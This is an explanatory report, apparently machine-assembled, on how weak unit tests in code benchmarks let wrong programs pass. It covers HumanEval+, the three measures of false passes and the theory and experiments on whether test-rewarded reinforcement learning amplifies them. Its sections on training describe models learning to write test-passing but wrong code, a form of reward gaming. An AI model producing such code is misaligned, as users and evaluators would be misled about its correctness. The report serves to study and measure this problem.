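# Do weak unit tests inflate scores more for models trained to pass tests than for base models?

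## How code is scored with unit tests, and why training might change the error

Researchers mostly measure how well a language model writes code by running the code. Each task has a description, which the model is given, and a set of unit tests, which it usually does not see. A unit test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the known right answer. A program passes if it gets every test right, and the pass rate is the percentage of programs that pass. This method needs no human reader, and it scores programs that behave the same way equally, however differently they are written. But the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, so some wrong programs pass, and the pass rate can be higher than the percentage of programs that are correct. The size of this error may depend on how the model was trained, in which case comparisons between models can be wrong too.

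Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks published in 2021. OpenAI's HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python tasks. Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has 974 short, crowd-sourced Python tasks with about three tests each.

### A wrong program that passes

Here is an invented task in the style of MBPP, with three tests and a program that a model might plausibly write for it:

```python
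# Task: return the second-largest distinct value in a list of integers.

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([5, -1]) == -1

def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The program sorts the list in ascending order and takes the next-to-last item. It passes all three tests. On the list [5, 5, 3] the right answer is 3, but the program returns 5, because sorting keeps the duplicate. A fourth test with a repeated maximum would have caught this error.

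A program like this is a *false pass*, meaning that it passes the tests used for scoring but does not do what the task asks. Many papers call it a false positive. Nothing about this program suggests cheating, since a hurried programmer might write the same thing. A set of tests that accepts some wrong programs is a *weak suite*.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar real case. A HumanEval task asks for the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements correctly, but its last line converted the list to a set and back, which doesn't preserve the order. On HumanEval's inputs the elements happened to come out in order anyway, so the program passed.

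### How EvalPlus strengthened the tests

To find out how common such programs were, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to an existing benchmark. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT the reference solution, which is the program that the benchmark's makers supply as correct, and some existing tests. ChatGPT then generates about 30 difficult inputs per task. EvalPlus creates about a thousand more by mutating these according to their type, for example by adding one to an integer or by dropping or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs, so no human has to work them out, and any program whose outputs differ fails.

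This only works if the reference solution is correct and the inputs are valid. The team found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected December 31, and rewrote the whole set. They also wrote explicit input conditions for 83 tasks, so that a program would not fail because of an input the task was not meant to cover.

The result, HumanEval+, is an *extended suite*, a larger set of tests for the same tasks. It has an average of 764 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. The scores below are for one program per task, and none of the models is near the current state of the art.

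| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9 | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.8 |

The often-quoted drops from this work, such as "up to 23.1%" for a single program per task, are relative to each model's original score. InCoder's 23.1% drop was only 3.7 percentage points.

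The number of tests is a poor guide to their strength. Liu and colleagues also cut HumanEval+ down to about 16 tests per task, choosing tests that together exercised the same parts of the code as the full suite and caught the same planted bugs and the same wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small suite and 76.2% on the full one, so most of the drop came from a few well-chosen inputs. The same project later extended MBPP in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts 3.1 tests per task in MBPP and 105.4 in MBPP+.

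### How weak newer suites are

LiveCodeBench is a newer benchmark that collects problems from programming contests. Its tests largely use automatically generated inputs, with outputs taken from a correct solution. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a paper on how models repair bugs, gives LiveCodeBench a false-positive rate of "6.5% in a sample of 101 examples" and credits the figure to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

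The July 2025 text by Ma and colleagues does not contain the figure 6.5%, but it does compare two test suites on 101 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, using submissions already known to be wrong. With 40 tests per problem, LiveCodeBench's own suite caught 78.85% of the wrong submissions, and a strengthened suite built by the team caught 93.44%. The strengthened suite therefore missed 6.56%, which is almost certainly the origin of the 6.5%. If so, the 6.5% is a share of the wrong submissions, and 101 is the number of problems. LiveCodeBench's own suite missed 21.15% of the wrong submissions, more than three times as many.

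The 21% figure may be too high for model-written code, because human contestants wrote the wrong submissions, and Ma and colleagues found that tests made with language models miss human bugs more often than language models' bugs. They also explain why adding more generated tests stops helping, which is that tests from one generator tend to miss the same bugs. If *p* is the average chance that a single test exposes a given wrong program, and ρ is the average correlation between tests, then in their approximate model the share of wrong programs caught levels off near 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ), however many tests one adds. With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the ceiling is about 83%.

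Other studies measure a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a similar check on repaired programs, in which LeetCode rejected only 4 of 216 (1.85%). The paper sensibly explains that a repair starts from a program that was nearly right, which leaves less room for new mistakes. But it compares the 1.85%, which is a share of passing programs, with 6.5%, which is a share of wrong programs.

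Benchmarks for coding agents, which work through longer tasks on their own, do no better. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit of 4,487 passing attempts on several recent ones. Additional tests, each of which the reference solution passed, refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). Careful experts seem able to write tests that accept far fewer wrong programs, but still some. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examines a sample of submissions accepted by the official suites that AtCoder uses to judge human contestants, and reports verified bugs in 2.9% of them, spread over 74 of 106 problems.

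Tests also reject some correct programs. *CodeAssay* (2026) repaired the tests and descriptions in its own benchmark and regraded 1,890 stored programs. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate barely changed even though 9% of the verdicts did. Failing stronger tests does not always prove that a program is wrong. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), about 10% of the solutions generated for 540 HumanEval and MBPP tasks passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, but the task description often did not specify the behavior that the hidden tests required.

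### Three kinds of training

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, including code. A *supervised model* is a base model further trained to imitate example solutions. A *test-optimized model* has been trained by reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests. Papers use these terms loosely. "Base" often means whatever model a training run starts from, which may already follow instructions. Zhang's runs, for example, start from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

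*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compares models at different stages of training on 270 held-out tasks (ones the model did not train on) from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The model labeled "Base" solved 31.9% of them, the supervised version 35.2%, and a version with reinforcement learning for correctness alone 39.6%. The last step added 4.4 points. That gain is small compared with the error rates above, so it matters a good deal whether the extra passes are correct programs.

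That last step is usually *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward. For code, the program is the test suite. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

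One step on the invented task would go like this. The model writes eight programs, the group size in Zhang's runs. The trainer runs the three asserts on each program and gives a reward of 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose three programs are correct, two are the sorting program above, and three fail. Five of the eight earn a reward, so the average is 0.625. In the simplified formula in *Ockhamareto* (2026), each program's *advantage* is its reward minus this average:

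A = r − mean(r)

That comes to +0.375 for each program that passed and −0.625 for each that failed. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1. The trainer then adjusts the model to make the above-average programs more likely and the others less likely.

Training reinforces the two sorting programs exactly as much as the three correct ones. If all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that step, even if all eight contain the same bug.

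### Two opposed expectations

On one view, a model rewarded for passing tests will learn to write whatever passes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, makes the point more generally. In an idealized analysis, GRPO raises the chance of success above that of the starting model for any reward of 0 or 1, so it amplifies whatever the tests accept, including false passes. Zhang adds that these errors do not average out as random grading mistakes would, because a weak suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. Neither point establishes how the mix of correct and wrong programs among those that pass will change. In the example above, the correct programs gain as well, and nothing so far explains why the wrong ones should gain faster.

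Training might instead reduce the error by making the model better at programming, so that it writes fewer wrong programs of any kind. Suppose training cuts the number of wrong programs from 50 in 100 to 20 in 100, and the tests pass one in five wrong programs both before and after. False passes then fall from 10 to 4.

The HumanEval scores in the table, converted back into tasks, suggest that the assumption of a constant one in five may not hold. By the standard of HumanEval+, GPT-J got 147 of the 164 tasks wrong, and 3 of those wrong programs had passed HumanEval. GPT-4 got only 39 wrong, but 20 of them had passed. This is probably because a weak model's programs fail even simple tests, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are in corner cases that a few simple tests don't cover. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, reports that every model's score fell as the number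 of test cases grew, even for reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greater ability can therefore reduce the number of wrong programs while making each one harder to catch.

An error of constant size would do little harm to a comparison between models, though it would still matter to someone who plans to use the code. Suppose a base model scores 60% and a test-optimized model scores 70%. If weak tests add 5 points to both scores, the true rates are 55% and 65%, and the gap is still 10 points. If they add 3 points to the base model's score and 9 to the other's, the true gap is only 4 points. If they add 9 points to the base model's score and 3 to the other's, the true gap is 16 points, and the published scores understate the benefit of the training.

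The table includes a case where the error differed between models. ChatGPT led Phind-CodeLlama by 1.9 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 3.7 on HumanEval+. The two models differ in their makers, their data and much else, so we can't attribute the reversal to the training method alone.

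## Three ways to measure false passes, and why they can disagree

Papers report false passes as points added to the score, as a share of wrong programs, or as a share of passing programs. Training can raise one of these numbers while lowering another, so the claim that training makes false passes more common is ambiguous without a stated measure.

### The three measures

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them correct and 60 wrong. Assume for now that the tests accept every correct program. If they also accept 6 of the wrong ones, 46 programs pass.

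- The *false-pass rate*, f, is the share of wrong programs that pass. Here it is 6 out of 60, or 10%.
- *Inflation* is the measured pass rate minus the true rate of correct programs. Here it is 46 − 40, or 6 percentage points.
- The *false share of passes*, φ (the Greek letter phi), is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Here it is 6 out of 46, or 13.0%.

For the general case, let q be the true rate of correct programs. The remaining 1 − q are wrong, and a share f of those pass. The pass rate p is the correct programs plus the false passes:

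p = q + f(1 − q)

Subtracting q leaves the inflation, and dividing the inflation by p gives the false share of passes:

inflation = f(1 − q)

φ = f(1 − q) / p

The value of f depends on both the tests and which wrong programs the model writes. The three asserts in the second-largest example catch any program that always crashes, but they accept any program whose only fault is its handling of duplicates. On those tests, f would be near 0 for a model whose wrong programs mostly crash and near 1 for a model whose wrong programs mostly mishandle duplicates.

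### A base model and a test-optimized model

Suppose the model above is a base model, and reinforcement learning raises its rate of correct programs from 40% to 70%. The table shows two possible outcomes for f.

| Model | q | f | p | Inflation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 10% | 46% | 6 points | 13.0% |
| Test-optimized, same f | 70% | 10% | 73% | 3 points | 4.1% |
| Test-optimized, higher f | 70% | 30% | 79% | 9 points | 11.4% |

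If f stays at 10%, inflation halves because the trained model writes 30 wrong programs instead of 60. The measured gap between the models is 27 points and the true gap is 30, so the weak tests understate the benefit of training.

If f rises to 30%, the tests accept 9 of the 30 wrong programs. The measured gap grows to 33 points, so the weak tests overstate the benefit. φ is still lower than the base model's, because correct passes have grown from 40 to 70 while false passes have grown only from 6 to 9. Weak tests therefore add more points to this model's score, even though a program that passes is more likely to be correct than one from the base model. The answer to the title question depends on whether inflation means the points added to the score or the share of passes that are false.

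The measures disagree in the HumanEval scores from the previous section, if HumanEval+ is taken as the truth. GPT-J's 3 false passes were 2% of its wrong programs (f) and 15.0% of its passing ones (φ). GPT-4's 20 false passes were 51% of its wrong programs and 13.8% of its passing ones. GPT-4 therefore had higher f and higher inflation, but slightly lower φ. GPT-J had too few false passes for the small difference in φ to be meaningful. The difference in f is 25-fold, but part of it is unavoidable, because f can't exceed the pass rate when all correct programs pass, and GPT-J's pass rate was only 12.2%.

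### The break-even point

Call the base model 1 and the test-optimized model 2. Weak tests inflate the second model's score more when f₂(1 − q₂) is greater than f₁(1 − q₁). Dividing both sides by 1 − q₂ gives the break-even condition:

f₂ > f₁(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₂)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.30, or 0.20. Training halved the number of wrong programs, so the share of them that the tests accept must more than double before inflation rises. At 0.20, both scores are 6 points too high, so the measured gap of 30 points is correct.

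The false share of passes has a higher break-even point. It rises only if false passes grow faster than correct ones, which requires

f₂ > f₁ × [(1 − q₁) / q₁] × [q₂ / (1 − q₂)]

This comes to 0.35 in the example. If the trained model's f is between 0.10 and 0.20, only the false-pass rate has gone up. Between 0.20 and 0.35, inflation has gone up too, but φ is still down. Above 0.35, all three measures have gone up.

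When training improves a model only slightly, the ratio (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₂) is close to 1, so a small rise in f is enough to inflate the trained model's score more than the original's. The coding agents in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* went from 35.2% to 39.6% when reinforcement learning followed supervised training. If those were the true rates and the supervised model's f were 10%, the break-even value would be about 10.7%. An f of 15% after training would add 2.6 points to a true gain of 4.4. After a large improvement, f can rise further before inflation increases, because far fewer wrong programs remain for the tests to accept.

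### Equal and unequal errors

Epidemiologists have long faced the same arithmetic when they use an imperfect diagnostic test to compare how common a disease is in exposed and unexposed people. For code, the training method corresponds to the exposure, a correct program to a case of the disease, and the test suite to the diagnostic test. The suite's *sensitivity* is the share of correct programs that pass it, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect programs that fail it, so f is 1 minus the specificity.

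The standard distinction appears in a teaching text from the University of North Carolina by Alexander, Lopes and colleagues (2015), *Sources of Systematic Error or Bias*. Misclassification of an outcome is *non-differential* if the errors are equally common in both groups, and *differential* if they are not. With equal errors and perfect sensitivity, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

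p₂ − p₁ = (1 − f)(q₂ − q₁)

The measured gap is then smaller than the true one, but it keeps the same sign unless the tests accept everything. In the example, the 27 points are 0.9 × 30.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) uses this to correct clinical trial results. When sensitivity is perfect, dividing the observed difference between groups by the specificity gives the true difference. The paper also corrects for both kinds of error in a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), where a questionnaire with 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity classed 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group as having normal erectile function. The correction lowered these figures to 43% and 2%, which widened the difference from 34 points to about 40. The placebo group's figure fell further because more of its men lacked normal function and could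 be wrongly classed as having it, just as a base model writes more wrong programs that could falsely pass.

Alexander and colleagues conclude that equal errors cannot by themselves explain a positive finding, because such errors shrink differences. Using the same tests on two models does not make f the same, because the models may make different kinds of mistakes. I think the most natural mistake here is to assume that it does, and to conclude that the measured improvement is, if anything, too small.

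When the models' error rates differ, the measured gap is the true gap plus the second model's inflation minus the first's. Errors in measuring an outcome can bias a result in either direction if they differ between groups, according to *Information bias*, a handbook chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. In the two-model example, an f₂ of 15% shrinks the 30-point gap to 28.5 points, and an f₂ of 30% widens it to 33.

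Unequal errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a supervised model has q = 72% and f = 10%, and a test-optimized model has q = 70% and f = 30%. The supervised model is 2 points better, but it measures 74.8% and the test-optimized model measures 79%, so it appears 4.2 points worse. The ranking of ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval was reversed in the same way. Judged by HumanEval+, ChatGPT had 16 false passes among 60 wrong programs, an f of 27%, and Phind-CodeLlama had 7 among 54, an f of 13%.

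### Tests that reject correct programs

Real suites also fail some correct programs. Let g be the share of correct programs that fail. The pass rate becomes

p = (1 − g)q + f(1 − q)

and inflation becomes f(1 − q) − gq, which can be negative. The false share of passes is still f(1 − q) / p, with the new p.

Suppose g is 5% and f is 10% for both models in the example. The base model now scores 44%, and the test-optimized model scores 69.5%, slightly below its true rate. The measured gap falls to 25.5 points, which is the true gap times 1 − f − g. Rejecting correct programs lowers the test-optimized model's score more, because more of its programs are correct. The break-even value of f₂ therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

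A test with a wrong expected answer can cause such rejections. *CVeDRL* (2026), which studies tests written by a language model, allows for such errors and requires a program to pass every test. If 98% of the tests are valid and their faults are independent, a correct program has only an 82% chance of passing ten of them. Adding tests can therefore lower f while raising g.

The two errors can also offset each other, so an inflation near zero doesn't show that false passes are rare. If the new verdicts in the *CodeAssay* regrading are right, the original inflation was −0.2 points, even though the old tests accepted 83 wrong programs.

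If f and g are known, one can work backward from the pass rate to the true rate:

q = (p − f) / (1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it separately to each group when the error rates may differ. For the test-optimized model, with a pass rate of 79% and no rejected correct programs, the formula gives the true 70% if we use the model's own f of 30%, but 76.7% if we use the base model's f of 10%.

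Their medical example also shows how much f and φ can differ. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The test's estimated specificity was 96.9%, so it wrongly flagged only about 3% of people without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. This estimate is very uncertain, partly because the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. An estimate of f from a few dozen wrong programs would be uncertain for the same reason.

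### Which measure answers which question

Inflation is the measure to use for the title question as most people would read it, because benchmark scores and the gaps between them are in percentage points. If two models' scores are inflated equally, the gap between them stays the same, but both scores are still too high. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of how common workplace hazards are, makes a similar distinction, noting that even non-differential errors (those that don't differ between groups) bias an estimate for a single group.

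For relative improvements, φ is the measure that matters. The true rate is p(1 − φ) if correct programs always pass, so

p₂ / p₁ = (q₂ / q₁) × (1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ₂)

In the example with the higher f, the trained model truly solves 1.75 times as many tasks as the base model, but the measured ratio is 79/46, or 1.72. Weak tests therefore make the gain look larger in points but smaller as a ratio. φ is also the measure that matters to a programmer about to use code that has passed, and an audit of passing programs can estimate it directly.

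The false-pass rate f is a narrower measure that shows whether the model's remaining mistakes have become harder for the tests to catch. Training may raise f by removing the easily caught mistakes first, so a rise in f is not in itself evidence of cheating.

### What published figures measure

The term "false positive rate" can mean either f or φ. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses it to mean f. A deliberately flawed code checker accepted 55.7% of the incorrect programs it received, on average over ten runs. None of the programs it received were correct, so φ would have been 100% for any checker that accepted at least one.

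Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use the term for φ, the share of passing programs that are wrong. They sampled programs from weaker and stronger models, kept those that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, and ran the extended suites on them. Weaker models had a higher φ. A higher φ does not establish that the tests accept weak models' wrong programs more often. In the two-model example, φ falls from 13.0% to 4.1% while f stays the same, and in the HumanEval comparison the stronger model had a much higher f.

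*Checking the Checkers* defines the rate as f and mistakenly describes Zhang's figure of 15.30% that way, as the share of programs rejected by MBPP+ that the original MBPP tests accept. The figure is φ, because Zhang's audit divides by the programs that passed the original tests. Zhang's paper describes another figure, 8.82%, once as a share of rewarded programs and once as a share of all programs from the models trained on the original tests. Only the second description fits the φ of about 15% that the paper reports for the same runs. About half of all those programs passed both suites. If we count the rest as wrong, these runs had an inflation of 8.8 points, a φ of about 15% and an f of about 18%.

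These figures count every program that fails MBPP+ as wrong, but Zhang inspected the apparent false passes and found that only about half were verifiably wrong. Faulty tests in an extended suite exaggerate all three measures.

The relative drops that Liu and colleagues report for HumanEval+ are also values of φ, again treating the extended suite as the truth. InCoder's 23.1% is 6 false passes out of 26 passes. For LiveCodeBench, Ma and colleagues' 21.15% is a value of f, and their 20% and 40% are values of φ.

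If a study reports its pass rate and one of the measures, readers can usually calculate the others. If correct programs always pass, inflation is φp, and f is φp / (1 − p + φp). For training runs, *Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting both f and g on the model's own programs, at the start and end of training. Measuring them only once, on a fixed set of programs, would miss any change that training causes.

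The measures can disagree about changes during training as well as differences between models. In Zhang's 800-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the share of passes that were false had no clear trend. By one estimate, false passes as a share of all programs rose by about 0.16 percentage points per 100 steps, though a second estimate was also consistent with no rise. Correct passes were increasing too, which kept down the false share of passes.

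## What a test-passing reward does to wrong programs in theory

A false pass earns the same reward as a correct program, so the reward favors both over programs that fail. This raises the false-pass rate f but gives neither false passes nor correct programs a direct advantage over the other. In a simplified form of RLVR that can be solved exactly, the false share of passes, φ, stays at its starting value while inflation grows. In real training, φ can rise or fall, so the exact solution serves best as a baseline.

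### The reward as a filter

RLVR often combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a task x, let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the starting model (the *reference model*) writes the program y, and let π(y|x) be the same probability after training. The reward r(x,y) is 1 if y passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

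where both sums run over all possible programs. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

To find the best probabilities, imagine adding a little probability to one program. The objective then changes at the rate

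r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every program. If it were not, moving some probability from a program with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The star marks the optimum. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all programs makes the probabilities add up to 1.

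The exponential factor is exp(0), or 1, for a failing program and exp(1/β), which is larger than 1, for every passing program, correct or not. So if the starting model writes correct programs six times as often as false passes, the optimal trained model does too.

This result is well known. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes the β → 0 limit as a filter that removes rejected answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. It credits part of the argument to earlier work by Korbak and colleagues. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that among all models that always pass, this filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Both papers call the accepted answers correct or valid and study how varied those answers remain. The same mathematics applies to wrong programs that a weak test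 suite accepts.

### One task

Suppose the starting model writes a correct program for one task 30% of the time, a false pass 5% and a failing program 65%. The table shows the optimum as β decreases.

| | Correct | False pass | Failing | Inflation | f | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 points | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| β = 1 | 50.9% | 8.5% | 40.6% | 8.5 points | 17.3% | 14.3% |
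| β = 0.2 | 84.7% | 14.1% | 1.2% | 14.1 points | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| β approaching 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3 points | 100% | 14.3% |

Training nearly triples the share of correct programs here and cuts the share of wrong programs from 70% to 14.3%, but all the remaining wrong programs are false passes. The pass rate rises by 65 points and the true rate by 55.7, so the tests overstate the gain by 9.3 points. The measured relative gain is still correct, since both rates are 2.86 times as high as before.

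With φ fixed, inflation grows in proportion to the pass rate. The earlier example in which training left f at 10% and halved the inflation can't occur in this model, because a false pass never loses probability. Inflation can fall only if something other than the filter reduces φ by a larger factor than the pass rate rises.

The effect is largest on tasks that the starting model rarely solves. Suppose it writes a wrong program that passes the tests once in 100 attempts and a correct program once in 10,000. Inflation on that task is 1 point before training and 99 points at the limit of training. An actual training run might never get that far, because a group of eight programs would seldom contain one that passes.

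### Several tasks pooled together

Papers usually report φ for a whole benchmark, adding up the passing programs from all tasks. This pooled figure can change even if the mix on every task stays the same.

Suppose the starting model attempts two tasks equally often. On task A, 60% of its programs are correct and none are false passes. On task B, 5% are correct and 15% are false passes.

| | Task A: correct, false | Task B: correct, false | Pooled φ |
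|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60%, 0% | 5%, 15% | 15/80 = 18.75% |
| β approaching 0 | 100%, 0% | 25%, 75% | 75/200 = 37.5% |

φ stays at 0% on task A and 75% on task B. The pooled φ doubles because task B had more room to improve, so its share of the passing programs rises from a quarter to half.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the general formula. Let a be the starting model's pass rate on a task. Between the starting model and the limit, the pooled φ changes by

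−Cov(a, φ) / mean(a)

where the covariance and the mean are taken across tasks. The change is positive if false passes make up more of the passes on hard tasks, as in the example, and negative if they make up more on easy ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, described below, filtering alone would have raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points. A rise of that kind is real inflation, but it doesn't mean that training taught the model to prefer false passes. To test for such a preference, one has to compare φ task by task.

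### Training tasks and held-out tasks

All of this concerns the tasks and tests used in training. Benchmarks normally consist of held-out tasks, where no program earned a reward, so nothing forces f toward 100%. The result applies to benchmarks only to the extent that the behavior the model learned in training carries over to new tasks.

Suppose the training tests rarely include repeated values, like the three tests for the second-largest number. Programs that mishandle repeated values still earn rewards, so the model keeps writing them. These programs become false passes on a held-out task whose tests also lack repeated values, but they fail if the tests include them, which makes the score lower but more accurate. Inflation should therefore be greater on a benchmark whose tests have the same gaps as the training tests than on one with different gaps.

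### Why real training departs from the filter

The derivation needs a β above zero, but many training runs have no KL penalty. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), for example, set β to zero in the coding experiments in *Rate or Fate?*. Without the penalty, any model that always passes gets an average reward of 1, whether it writes only correct programs, only false passes or a mixture. These models all score equally on the objective, so which one results depends on the path training takes.

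A small positive β doesn't fully solve this. A real network usually can't reproduce the filtered probabilities exactly, and Dymetman shows that a model that rarely fails then scores better on the objective than one that keeps the right mix. His toy example has five possible answers, three of them accepted, and the filtered model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect model stays close to this mix but fails 7% of the time. A second fails only 2% of the time but gives the third answer a probability of 0.88, and it scores better than the first when β is below about 0.06. The second model's φ would be 90% instead of the filtered model's 36% if the third answer were the only false pass, and 5% instead of 20% if the first answer were.

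Training by small steps also tends to favor whichever accepted answer is already more likely. Li and colleagues work this out for the simplest case, in which every answer has its own adjustable parameter. For two accepted answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, on a task with pass rate V, the logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

The likelier answer pulls ahead until nearly all answers pass. The formula compares individual answers, so correct programs don't necessarily benefit from starting at 30% against 5% in the one-task example. If the 30% consists of thirty different correct programs at 1% each, and the 5% is one common mistake, the mistake pulls further ahead of each correct program. Rad and colleagues find a similar effect when they group answers by solution method. In their idealized analysis, the good method that is most common at the start eventually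 takes over. On a weak test suite, a wrong method that always passes would earn the same reward as a good one.

The third departure comes from the fact that all tasks share one set of parameters. An update that makes a habit more likely on one task usually makes it more likely on others. Consider a wrong habit that a share u of the tasks' tests accept. Where the tests accept it, it earns 1 against an average of V, an advantage of 1 − V. Where they reject it, its advantage is −V. If the model shows the habit equally often on all tasks and the updates carry over equally well, the total push on it is proportional to

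u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

So the habit gains if the share of tasks that accept it is larger than the pass rate. If 60% of the test suites miss a habit, training strengthens it while the pass rate is below 60% and weakens it afterward. If only 5% miss it, training weakens it almost from the start, because the other 95% catch it. This is one way training on a weak suite can make false passes rarer. Li and colleagues derive a more general formula that weights each task by how often the model shows the habit there and by how strongly the updates carry over. Their measurements suggest the formula is a rough guide. It gave the right direction for the effect of other tasks at 70% of the individual prompts they checked, and what it left out was about as large as what it covered.

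Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state an exact condition for the pooled φ to grow under idealized gradient training with no KL penalty. For each group of programs, let s be the direction of parameter change that raises the group's probability fastest, with the subscripts G for correct programs, H for false passes and N for failing ones. Then φ grows at a given moment if and only if

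(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + φ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, because false passes contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewards, and that contribution makes them more likely. The first term is positive if the changes that turn failing programs into correct ones also make false passes more likely relative to correct programs, and negative if they make them less likely. φ falls only if the first term is negative and larger in magnitude than the second. That may well happen when a model learns to handle edge cases on tasks that test for them. Whether this condition holds can change during training, so it doesn't predict the final φ.

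### An experiment with shared mistakes

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared parameters on multiplication of two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. An answer was any two-digit string from 00 to 99. The model was a transformer with only 101,706 parameters. The problem was small enough for the team to compute the exact probability of all 100 answers to every prompt at every step.

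Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on example answers, so the starting model was a supervised model in this report's terms. Some prompts had mostly correct examples and others mostly random ones, and 3% of the examples were wrong answers that the checker would later accept. The starting model answered correctly 44.1% of the time, and its false share averaged 0.128 over the prompts.

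For each of the 64 prompts, the checker accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 possible wrong answers. Versions of the checker ranged from accepting a different wrong answer on each prompt to accepting the same one on all 64. Every version therefore had the same false-positive rate, 1 in 99. This rate is a share of possible wrong answers, so it differs from f, which depends on what the model writes.

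If training had acted as a pure filter, the false share would have stayed at 0.128. When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one prompt, the false share fell to 0.025 and true accuracy was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was acceptable on every prompt, the false share ended at 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0%.

These figures also show that the three measures can diverge widely. About 47.5% of the starting model's answers passed, so its inflation was about 3.4 points and its f about 6%. By the end nearly all answers passed, and f was close to 100% both with separate wrong answers and with a shared one. Inflation was about 2.6 points with separate wrong answers and 16 with a shared one. In the favorable case, with separate wrong answers, the false share fell by four-fifths, but inflation fell only slightly because the pass rate had doubled.

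The runs behind the 0.160 average varied widely. The experiment used ten random seeds per setting. With the shared wrong answer, five runs ended with a false share of 0.08 or less, four ended between 0.14 and 0.22, and one reached 0.56. The median was 0.11, lower than at the start. At this setting, shared mistakes survived much better than isolated ones, but the experiment doesn't establish that training makes them more common.

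The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect. The table shows the average change in the false share with Adam, a standard optimizer.

| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong answer | All prompts accept the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

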